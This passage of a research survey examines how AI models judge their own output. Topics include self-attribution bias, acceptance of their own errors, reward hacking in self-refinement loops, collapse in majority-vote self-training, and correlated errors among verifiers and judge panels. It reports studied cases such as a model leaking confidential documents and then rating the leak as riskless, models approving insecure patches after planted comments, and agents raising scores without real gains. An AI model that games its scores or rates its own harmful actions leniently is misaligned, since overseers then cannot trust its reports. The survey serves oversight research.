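The blind spot seems to come largely from training. In several common datasets for teaching models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on", which often introduce a correction. In two large datasets of worked reasoning, the typical example contains 30 to 170 such words. Training one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 5,306 reasoning examples cut its blind spot by 76.0%. Adding "Wait" after the planted error, with no training, cut the average blind spot by 89.3%.

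Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, had little or no blind spot. Some did slightly better when the error was in their own reply. The 64.5% figure is therefore a poor guide to these models.

### Rating work it has just finished

Correcting an error midway through an answer is different from rating a finished piece of work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, measured the second. They asked ten models to rate how correct or how risky certain actions were, including computer code and emails, and varied how each action reached the judge:

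- **New session:** the action appears in the user's message, with no sign that the model produced it.
- **Next turn:** the action appears as the model's previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same reply:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single response.

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action more favourably in the second or third arrangement than in the first. It differs from self-preference because the judge rates the same action each time, rather than choosing between its own work and someone else's.

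In one test, GPT-5 wrote patches (small changes to a program) for real software problems and rated their correctness. Automatic tests then showed which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated the patches in a new session, it gave a working patch a higher rating than a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when it rated them in the turn after writing them, and to 89% when it rated them in the same reply. GPT-5 could evidently tell working patches from failing ones, so a lack of ability can't explain the drop. The bias mostly raised the ratings of failing patches and had less effect on working ones.

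Some of the shifts were much larger. Khullar and colleagues planted comments in code that led models to write insecure patches, and in one setup the models became five times as likely to approve those patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new session, but 0 after it had leaked them itself. Shifts towards greater severity were five to ten times rarer.

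Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference to how it judged the patch. In a new session, a judge's average score usually stayed within half a point out of ten whether the instructions named the judge itself, another model or nobody as the author. The large shifts came when the model had just produced the work in the same conversation. For the town's adviser, changing the stated author may therefore matter less than starting a new session.

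The layout of the conversation alone doesn't explain this. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same layouts, it still rated working patches above failing ones 99% of the time. For code, the bias was strongest when the judge had written what it was rating, and it often disappeared when another model had. This suggests that the judge recognises its own output in some way. Alternatively, producing an answer may commit the model to it, much as people defend a decision once they have made it. Khullar and colleagues did not establish the mechanism. Ratings also shifted in a set of computer-use scenarios in which the judge had written none of the actions, so real authorship isn't always necessary.

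A judge that does well on examples written by others can still rate its own work more leniently once it is in use, so developers who test it on such examples can miss the bias. These experiments used short, fairly simple conversations, so they do not show how large the bias would be in a long working session.

Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before it rated the risk of code, and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. But Chen and colleagues found that longer reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. The difference may lie in the task. A judge comparing two answers can use its reasoning to work out which is right, but a judge rating its own finished answer has no other answer to compare it with.

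### Errors with the author hidden

A new session removes most of the leniency that Khullar and colleagues measured, but it cannot give the model knowledge it lacks. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models accept their own errors when every check takes place in a new session with the author hidden.

In one study, six small open models that can read images answered questions about medical images such as scans. Each model then acted as a checker, accepting or rejecting one finished answer at a time. When checking their own answers, the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones on average.

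A checker might accept its own errors simply because it accepts nearly everything, so Jin and colleagues had all six models check the wrong answers of all six. This gave 122,364 judgments on 20,394 wrong answers. Every acceptance was a mistake. They then fitted a statistical model, which in simplified form is:

log-odds of acceptance = checker's leniency + persuasiveness of the author's errors + effect of the dataset + extra if checker and author are the same model

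The odds are the number of acceptances for each rejection. The first term adjusts for checkers that accept too many answers from all models, and the second for models whose errors fool checkers in general. Further terms adjust for differences between questions and for a particular checker's trouble with a particular question. The own-error effect is what remains after these adjustments, and Jin and colleagues report it as an odds ratio. A ratio of 3 means that the odds of accepting a wrong answer are three times as high when the checker wrote it.

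All six ratios were well above 1. The third column of the table converts them into percentages for a checker that accepts half of other models' errors. The last two columns come from a smaller experiment with equal numbers of correct and wrong answers.

| Checker | Odds ratio for its own errors | Own errors accepted, if it accepts 50% of others' | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers, in points | Extra acceptance of its own correct answers, in points |
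|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 90% | 13 | 14 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 84% | 36 | 10 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 81% | 18 | 8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 76% | 14 | 13 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 70% | 6 | 13 |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 70% | 19 | 5 |

Jin and colleagues ran the smaller experiment to test whether the effect was just self-preference. If it were, a checker would favour its correct answers as much as its wrong ones. On average, checkers favoured their wrong answers by 7.1 points more than their correct ones, which they take as evidence that self-preference is not the whole explanation. This evidence is weaker than that for the odds ratios. Gemma-4 accounts for much of the average difference, which is about 3.3 points for the other five checkers. No single checker showed a significant difference in odds after correction for multiple tests.

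The odds ratios probably arise partly because checkers don't know the correct answers. A checker's own wrong answers are all on questions it got wrong, while other models' wrong answers include many on questions it got right, where it can easily detect the error. The statistical model includes a term for how hard a particular question is for a checker, which should account for some of this difference, but perhaps not all of it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* identifies a similar problem in studies of self-preference.

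Another test by Jin and colleagues also points to ignorance rather than leniency. For each of 1,503 wrong answers, they asked the model that had given it to answer the question again without seeing its earlier answer. The models answered correctly only 8.3% of the time, and in 75.7% of cases they repeated the same error or gave an answer compatible with it. Leniency towards an earlier answer cannot explain most of these failures, because the models weren't shown one. The 8.3% is close to the share of natural errors that the models Tsui tested caught in a user's message, although the tasks and procedures were quite different.

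Jin and colleagues don't establish what causes the own-error effect, but suggest that answer style or shared blind spots may contribute. The familiarity that Awuni and colleagues measured may be another cause. Whatever the cause, the odds ratio matters for an undivided system because it measures how much higher the odds are that a model will pass its own error than another model's, even in a new session with no name attached.

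The size of the effect may not carry over to other tasks. The models were small, and five of them accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on a sample of medical images than on a sample of general ones. GPT-5 judged its own patches almost perfectly in a new session, so a capable model can do far better on a suitable task.

### Consistent and wrong

If a model writes an answer by one standard and judges it by another, its review of that answer is hard to interpret. The model may reject sound work for breaking a rule it never used, or overlook a rule it followed earlier. Developers might therefore prefer a model that applies its concepts the same way when generating and judging. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether that consistency is a sign of reliability in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*.

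The tests covered ten models and 491 concepts, such as "myocardial infarction" and "Bayes' rule". In each test, a model produces something with a required property and then judges whether the result has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then solves the rewritten question. If it picks another option, it is inconsistent. A consistency score of 0 means the model agrees with itself no more often than chance, and 1 means it always agrees with itself. The score is calculated without an answer key, so it doesn't measure whether the model is right.

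The scores varied widely between models. Mancoridis and Hitzig then compared the scores with a catalogue of medical mistakes that models had made and clinicians had confirmed. For each model and medical concept, they measured how often the model repeated the mistakes linked to that concept. They also controlled for the model's accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions, which averaged 90%.

The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. On the fitted curve, a 0.2 higher consistency score goes with about 25% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The town's adviser is consistent in this sense about pump upkeep, which it gets wrong at every step.

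The result comes from comparing ten models, not from an experiment that made a model more consistent. It was statistically significant, but only moderately so once Mancoridis and Hitzig allowed for the small number of models (p = 0.036). Within a single model, the concepts it applied most consistently were no more prone to mistakes than the others. A consistency score might therefore help a developer choose between models, but a user can't use it to identify which of a model's answers to distrust.

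The association also became considerably weaker when Mancoridis and Hitzig removed one of the twelve tests, in which the model writes a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. Such answers resemble a common fault in the medical catalogue, where a model gives broadly sound advice but leaves out a safety warning or the signs that a patient needs urgent care. A model that tends to say yes to any question will also approve most of its own work, so it may look consistent without applying its concepts carefully. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that separating this tendency from real consistency needs further work.

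## What changes when a system is optimised against its own judgement?

When a judge reviews finished work once, an error gets through only if the judge happens to miss it. Many AI systems also use the judge's verdict to produce the next version. A model may rewrite a text to raise its own score, or developers may train it on rewards that it gives itself. The optimizer's curse comes from choosing once among fixed options, but in these loops the options change each round in whatever direction raises the score, which removes the errors the judge can detect and keeps the ones it can't.

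Suppose the town's adviser drafts a flood plan with 20 flaws. When it judges the plan, it can notice 15 of them, such as a missing access road, but not the five that concern pumps. In each round it finds and removes half of the noticeable flaws that remain, but its rewrite adds one new flaw about pumps.

| Rewrites | Flaws the judge can notice | Flaws it cannot notice | Total | Share it cannot notice |
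|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 20 | 25% |
| 1 | 7.5 | 6 | 13.5 | 44% |
| 3 | 1.9 | 8 | 9.9 | 81% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 96% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 15 | 15.0 | 99.9% |

The adviser's score depends only on the flaws it can notice, so the score rises with every rewrite. The plan, however, improves for three rounds and then gets worse. If the rewrites added no new flaws, the total would fall to 5.5 after five rounds and never rise, but the council would still learn less and less from the adviser's approval about the flaws that remain.

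### Rewriting a text for one's own score

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, gave an early demonstration. One model played both author and judge, with different instructions for each role. They ran the experiment with GPT-3.5 and again with GPT-4, starting from 23 college application essays written by people. The loop had three steps:

1. The judge scores the current essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggests improvements.
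2. The author reads the scores and suggestions and rewrites the essay.
3. The new essay goes back to the judge, until the author has rewritten it five times.

Three people graded each version using the same rubric, without seeing earlier versions. A second copy of the judge, outside the loop, also scored each essay on its own.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. After the rewrites, the judge's scores were much higher than the human ones, and they stayed high when the human scores fell in the last round. This is reward hacking, which means raising a score without improving what it is supposed to measure. The human graders saw steady improvement only in grammar and punctuation. Depth, detail and style stopped improving after one rewrite or got worse towards the end.

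The copy of the judge outside the loop gave scores close to those of the human graders. GPT-3.5 could therefore judge these essays about as well as people did, so inability does not explain the inflated scores. The conversation history seems to matter more. Pan and colleagues varied how many earlier rounds the author and the judge could see. When both roles saw the same number of rounds, the gap between the judge and the human graders was clear, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. When the two roles saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a new session removes most of a model's leniency towards its own work.

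Pan and colleagues suspect that the author and the judge are prone to the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but they could not test this because they never used a different model as the judge. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were less inflated, and the human scores rose in the later rounds. Both models tested are now old, and essay quality is a matter of taste.

Later evidence comes from programming agents that repeatedly rewrite code to make it faster or better. In an earlier study reprinted in *SpecBench* (2026), Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues report that 73.8% of such efforts on one set of tasks, and 46.8% on another, improved the score without improving performance on the real task. These agents did not grade themselves. Their scores came from running the code, which is outside evidence, but the test was an easy-to-run substitute for the real task. Replacing a model's opinion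 with a measurement therefore does not stop reward hacking if the measurement leaves out part of what matters.

### Training on a majority vote

Rewriting changes the text but leaves the model as it was. In self-rewarding training, the model's own outputs supply the rewards that change it. A common version, test-time reinforcement learning, uses a majority vote:

1. The model receives a question without the correct answer and writes, for example, 32 solutions.
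2. The most common final answer becomes the label.
3. Solutions that reach this answer earn a reward, and the others earn nothing.
4. Training makes the rewarded solutions more likely, and the process repeats with other questions.

The model is both proposer and judge here, because its solutions decide which of them count as correct. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, worked out the effect on a single question. If p is the probability that the model gives the majority answer, training fully towards that label would change it to

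new p = c · p / (c · p + 1 − p)

where c is a number above 1 that depends on how far the training lets the model move. Real training steps go only part of the way. The formula multiplies the odds of the majority answer by c, whether or not the answer is right. Suppose the model gives one wrong answer 40% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time and various others the rest of the time. If c is 2 and the majority answer stays the same, five full steps raise the wrong answer to 96% and reduce the right one to 2%.

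Taking more samples does not fix this. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish labels that are wrong because the sample was unlucky from those that are wrong because the model's most likely answer is wrong. More samples help only with bad luck. If a model answers a yes-or-no question wrongly 60% of the time, the majority of 33 answers is wrong about 88% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 98%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that wrong majorities become much more common as questions get harder, so the labels are least reliable on the questions where the model most needs to improve.

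### Gains and collapses

Training a model on its own judgements can greatly raise or lower its accuracy. If training only made the model surer of its first preference on each question, it could improve accuracy little beyond what a vote already achieves. Wang and colleagues trained five small models by majority vote on each test's questions, without the answers, and then measured accuracy on the same questions.

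| Model | MATH-500, before → after | MMLU-Pro maths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 50.7% → 62.3% | 39.5% → 10.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.5% → 70.9% | 53.6% → 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.0% → 79.5% | 72.4% → 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 73.2% → 77.9% | 55.2% → 65.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3% → 57.4% | 43.5% → collapsed |

Every model improved on MATH-500. On the maths part of MMLU-Pro, the two models that started highest improved and the other three got worse. Starting accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because Llama started at only 40.3% on MATH-500 and gained 17 points. Wang and colleagues' own method makes more cautious updates when the vote is close, among other changes. With it, the smallest model rose to 45.3% on MMLU-Pro maths instead of falling to 10.9%, but the method cannot detect a wrong answer that wins by a wide margin.

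Longer training on more questions tends to end with accuracy falling. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems. At first, training on majority-vote answers worked at least as well as training on the true answers. Later, accuracy fell while the reward from the vote kept rising. They tuned four settings for each of five kinds of self-generated reward, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even with the most stable settings, it collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

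*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) shows that reward can rise during such a collapse. With the same base model, the average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. By the end, the model was answering "1" to almost every question, which is correct for about 2.4% of them.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for the gains. Training adds up the changes from many questions and applies the total to a single model. In the paper's measurements, a question's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. One wrong label therefore does little harm, and the main risk is that many wrong labels push the model in the same direction.

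To test this, they reversed some of the true rewards for a set of answers, either at random or by a shared rule based on answer length. They then compared the direction in which the model changed with the direction under the true rewards. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 an unrelated one and −1 the opposite. The correction for sampling noise can push estimates slightly above 1.

| Wrong rewards | Scattered at random | Following a shared rule |
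|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Larger batches of questions cancel more of the scattered errors but leave the shared ones. Majority voting behaved as if its errors were scattered. It got 7.5% of the rewards wrong, but its direction still matched the true one at 0.997. A model that answers "1" to everything seems to make shared errors instead, because the same mistake then wins the vote on question after question.

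Training with true answers helped more than training with voting, even though the two matched in direction. After 20 steps, the share of MATH-500 problems on which the majority of 64 answers was right had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting, and to 84.5% with true answers. Wilson and colleagues also found that voting errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than random errors would. Their runs were short and used one model, so they are better evidence about the early gains than about the later collapse.

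The two accounts partly conflict. Wilson and colleagues expect problems when training repeats the same questions long enough for errors to accumulate. But He and colleagues found that training on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while training on 512 or more collapsed. In one run, the majority answer was initially wrong for nearly all of the 32 problems, yet accuracy on other test problems still rose. They suggest that the model memorises a few isolated answers and otherwise hardly changes. They measured a much smaller overall change in the model with 32 problems than with 512, which supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

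A model can also reward itself by checking each answer, which works better when checking is easy. In the Countdown puzzle, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one takes only simple arithmetic. He and colleagues gave Qwen3-1.7B a separate prompt for checking its own solutions and trained it on the verdicts. Accuracy rose from just over 60% to more than 80%. The base version, which had no training in following instructions, succeeded with only one of two checking prompts. The model is still its own judge, so the result depends on its ability to do the checks. The pump plan would not meet that condition, because the adviser has no easy way to check its upkeep figure.

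Correcting a few wrong labels may help a great deal. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) identifies wrong self-made labels as the main cause of collapse and tests which ones are most worth correcting. Correcting the labels that would change the training signal most gave the largest gain, while training still collapsed when the same number of corrections were chosen in other ways. But this selection used the true answers, and a developer who had those would not need to create labels by voting.

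### When a checker makes the same mistake eight times

Shared errors also matter when a separate program checks the answers. In group-based reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question and a checker scores each one. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely, and those below it less likely.

Averaging over a group should reduce the effect of the checker's occasional mistakes, but only if they are independent. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers that the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B gave to maths questions. The checker was a program that uses fixed rules to compare each answer with a known solution, and it can reject a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

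The correlation between the checker's errors on answers in the same group was 0.53, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.56. The number of independent answers that would carry as much information as the group is therefore

8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7

One checker's errors on different answers to the same question can be correlated, probably because those answers tend to look alike. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units, where the checker only has to tidy the format, but 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. These figures compare one checker's errors across several answers, not the errors of two judges. Xin therefore argues that adding more checkers would not solve the problem.

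Part of the 0.53 figure may reflect how hard the questions are, since all eight answers in a group are to the same question. Xin calculated it from the checker's verdicts, not from human labels, and doesn't explain how to tell from those verdicts whether the checker made a mistake or the answer was really wrong. A partial run with a larger Qwen2.5 model gave 0.66, but that model was also compressed, so the two figures are hard to compare.

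The effect on training may also be milder than 1.7 suggests. If the checker wrongly rejects all eight answers, none scores above the group's average, so the scores don't push the model in any direction. The group is wasted, but the model doesn't learn a wrong answer from it. Xin suggests that shared errors may act mainly in this way, but presents this only as a plausible reading of the data and trained no model to test it.

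### Several judges instead of one

Developers often train language models against a reward model, which is trained on people's choices between outputs to predict which ones they will approve of. An ensemble combines several reward models or other judges. Averaging their scores reduces the effect of an error that only one of them makes. Taking the minimum is stricter, because an output scores well only if every judge rates it highly. Neither rule helps when all the judges make the same error. If every judge overrates a pump scheme by 7.5 million, the average and the minimum are both 7.5 million too high.

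An early study by Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) recounts that these ensembles helped more when the reward models already differed before their final training as judges than when they differed only in that final stage. Judges that share their pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text, can inherit the same weaknesses. Some failures could still be exploited in every member of the ensemble.

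Afrin and Shihab's main result puts a limit on how much an ensemble will overrate the output it selects. Suppose J judges score K outputs and the system picks the one with the highest average score. Each judge's errors average zero and have standard deviation σ, and the average error correlation between judges is ρ. If the errors are also roughly normal, then

average overestimate of the winner ≤ σ · √( 2 · ln K · (1 + (J − 1)ρ) / J )

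The limit grows slowly as the system searches more outputs. Adding judges lowers it, but only by averaging out the errors they don't share. The last fraction is 1 divided by the effective number of votes. That number is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), the same formula Xin applied to groups of answers. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number stays below two however many judges there are.

With the ten equal flood plans, one judge overrated the winner by 15.4 million on average. Averaging the scores of four independent judges would halve that to 7.7 million. If the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.5, averaging four of them would reduce it only to 12.2 million, and averaging a hundred would reduce it to 10.9 million.

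In tests with real judges, Afrin and Shihab found that a panel of four was worth about 1.5 independent judges. In another test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 maths questions, and up to five judges chose among them. Averaging all five judges' scores selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the questions, against 7.5% for the best single judge, but this difference could be due to chance. Using the minimum score instead of the average got one more question right, so neither rule was clearly better. The full panel gained 2.8 percentage points over the average single judge, with a confidence interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

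Afrin and Shihab prove that errors shared by all the judges can't be detected from the scores alone. If every judge overrates a plan by 7.5 million, the scores are the same as if the plan were worth 7.5 million more and the judges were right. Disagreement shows only the errors that differ between judges, so finding the shared part requires outside evidence about quality. A stronger judge is an imperfect substitute for that evidence, because its own random errors would look exactly like errors that the whole panel shares.

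Developers also have to measure the correlation on outputs that the optimised system produces. Afrin and Shihab's limit still holds when a search adapts to earlier scores, but only if the judges' errors stay within the assumed spread at every step, given everything the search has found so far. Optimisation can break this condition by moving the outputs towards cases where the judges err together.

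For example, suppose four judges' errors have a correlation of 0.9 on plans with pumps and 0.1 on other plans. On both kinds of plan, the errors average zero and have the same spread. If one plan in ten involves pumps before training, the overall correlation is 0.18 and the four judges are equivalent to 2.6 independent ones. If training against their scores raises the share of pump plans to nine in ten, the correlation rises to 0.82 and the same judges are equivalent to only 1.2. A council that measured the correlation only on the early plans would then overestimate its number of independent judges by more than a factor of two.

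## How far do AI errors repeat, within one model and across models?

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to ask the same model the same question again in a new session. How much this helps depends on whether the model makes the same error each time.

Suppose the council asks its adviser a hundred times for the yearly upkeep of the pumps and a hundred times for the cost of building the embankment. The upkeep answers average 50,000, with a standard deviation of 20,000, but the true figure is 300,000. The embankment answers average 14 million, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 2 million. A single embankment answer may be well off, but the average of a hundred has a standard deviation of only 0.2 million. The average upkeep figure is still 250,000 too low, even though a hundred answers seem to confirm it.

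Statisticians call the part of an error that recurs bias, which in this sense has nothing to do with favouritism, and the part that varies variance. For numerical estimates the two add up:

average squared error = bias² + variance

If the council averages E answers whose varying parts are independent, this becomes

average squared error = bias² + variance / E

A majority vote has the same limit: as Wang and colleagues pointed out, more samples correct only bad luck.

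### What asking again can fix

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same task at least 30 times and calculated incoherence, the share of total error that comes from variance. An incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same error every time, while 1 means all of the error varies and averaging enough answers would remove it. The tasks included graduate-level science questions and repairs to real software. The models, chosen in the summer of 2025, were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

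The main result is a reason to ask a model the same question again. On every kind of task, the share of error that varied between attempts grew as a model reasoned longer or took more actions, and on the longest tasks it made up most of the error. Long tasks also tend to be hard, so Hägele and colleagues separately compared the longer and shorter answers to each question. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the share of error that varied was considerably larger for the longer answers.

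If v is the share of squared error that comes from variance, averaging E answers leaves 1 − v + v/E of the squared error. Ten answers would leave 19% of it when v is 0.9, and 91% when v is 0.1. In a test with o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 answers to each science question. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same, as the formula predicts. An agent that acts in the world often can't average its attempts, because it can't undo an action and try again, but a council can average answers about a flood plan before anyone builds it.

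The varying share of error did not consistently rise or fall with model size. In the Qwen3 family, it fell with size on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy. In an artificial task, where small models learned to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a function, bias fell much faster with size than variance did. If real tasks follow that pattern, asking again will remove a growing share of the remaining errors as models grow.

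For the council, the size of the recurring error matters more than its share of total error, which can mislead. *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026) points out that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as highly incoherent although it hardly errs, while a broken model that always gives the same answer counts as coherent. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* (2026) argues that the Hot Mess paper's experiments on reasoning length do not settle its broader conclusion about how AI systems will fail.

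The figures may also overstate how much it helps to repeat the same prompt, because on the multiple-choice tests Hägele and colleagues changed the worked examples in the prompt between some of the attempts, and part of the variance comes from those changes. They could separate bias from variance only because they knew the right answers. The council doesn't know them, so it can see how much its adviser's answers vary but not how far their average is from the truth.

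### The errors that remain

Asking a model the same question again doesn't remove its recurring errors, and a second model helps with those only if its own recurring errors are different. Comparing single answers can make two models' recurring errors look less alike than they are. Suppose the errors in their single answers have a correlation of 0.4, and half of each model's squared error comes from errors that vary between attempts. If these varying errors are unrelated between the models, the correlation comes entirely from the recurring errors. If the recurring errors also average zero across questions, their correlation is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8.

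Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of several hundred models, using results from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the multiple-choice questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option.

| | HELM leaderboard | Hugging Face leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
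| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer when both err | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 33% | 13% |
| Pairs that agreed more than chance | 97.5% | 100% |

These percentages measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both err, not how often they err on the same questions. Such agreement matters for a judge, which will approve the proposer's wrong answer if it has reached the same one, but will at least object if it has reached a different one.

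Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because one wrong option in a question is often more tempting than the others. Mistakes in the answer key could also add to the agreement. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error, and accurate models would do this most often.

Choosing a model from another company removes little of the overlap. On HELM, Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agreed 2.2 points more, after allowing for accuracy. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more than two average ones. On Hugging Face, agreement was higher by 6.6 points for the same developer, 7.6 for the same architecture and about 5 for accuracy. The accurate models that a council would want as judges therefore make the most similar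 errors. A Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

A third dataset is closer to a judge's work. Twenty models rated how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairs by hand. They measured each model's error as its rating minus the human rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors had a correlation of about 0.65. That is probably too high, because a mistake in the human rating affects both models' errors.

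### Judges that share the proposer's error

To find out whether similar models judge each other more favourably, researchers need a measure of similarity that accuracy alone doesn't inflate. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will be both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. An older measure, error consistency, subtracts this chance agreement:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

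When two models are equally accurate, this equals their error correlation r. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement, because both are wrong. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, kept the formula and changed what goes into it. Their measure, CAPA, works as follows:

1. For each question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to the same option, and add up the products. Averaged over all questions, this is the observed agreement.
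2. Calculate the average probability that each model gives to the correct option.
3. Work out how often two unrelated models with those averages would agree, if they spread the rest of their probability evenly over the wrong options. This is the chance agreement.

Suppose two models answer questions with four options, and each gives the correct option a probability of 0.8 on average. The agreement expected by chance is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or 0.653. If the observed agreement is 0.75, CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or 0.28. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a negative value means they agree less.

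Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark 39 models' written answers to difficult questions as right or wrong without an answer key. The models also answered the same questions as multiple choice, and the study used those answers to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to each judge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's written answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, but on the multiple-choice version the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

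All nine judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them, partly because those models were more accurate. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, similarity and marks were still correlated for every judge, with correlations from 0.35 to 0.65.

They call this affinity bias, by analogy with interviewers who prefer candidates like themselves. As with self-preference, shared ignorance could produce it without any favouritism. Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for marking others. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it marked shared errors as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

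Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, which agrees with the leaderboard results. If that trend continues, replacing both the proposer and the judge with newer models would reduce errors but make the judge more likely to share the proposer's remaining ones.

### Nine judges and two votes

The formula for the effective number of votes, which Xin used for groups of answers, comes from comparing two variances. If n judges' errors all have variance σ² and every pair has correlation r, the average of their scores has an error variance of σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n. For m independent judges it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives

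m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average correlation on the main test was 0.391, so the nine models together were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At the same correlation, five judges would be worth 1.95 votes, and no panel, however large, could be worth more than 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

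In the main test, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. SNLI uses the same task with other sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judge picks which of two explanations fits a situation better. For each item in these three tests, 100 people had given an answer, and Kohli took the majority answer as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the judge picks the better of two chatbot replies.

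To estimate how much independence would help, Kohli simulated judges that each made one model's typical mistakes at its usual rate, but independently of the others. For the three language tests, the simulation also allowed for some items being harder than others.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
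| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| Actual accuracy of the panel | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |

On the three language tests, the panel fell 8 to 22 points short of the independent prediction. It beat the best single judge only on MNLI, and by a margin that could be due to chance. But finding the best judge requires knowing the right answers. The nine judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, so a council that picked one at random would do 4.5 points worse than the panel on average.

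All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items. They were right on 90.9% of those and wrong on about one in eleven. Kohli calculates that a unanimous verdict would be wrong only about once in 5,000 cases if the judges' errors were independent.

More complex ways of combining the votes helped little. The best stable method closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's result and the prediction for independent judges, even though some methods used the correct answers to set each judge's weight. Choosing one judge from each developer didn't help either. Those seven judges were worth 1.93 independent votes, and the two judges in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies.

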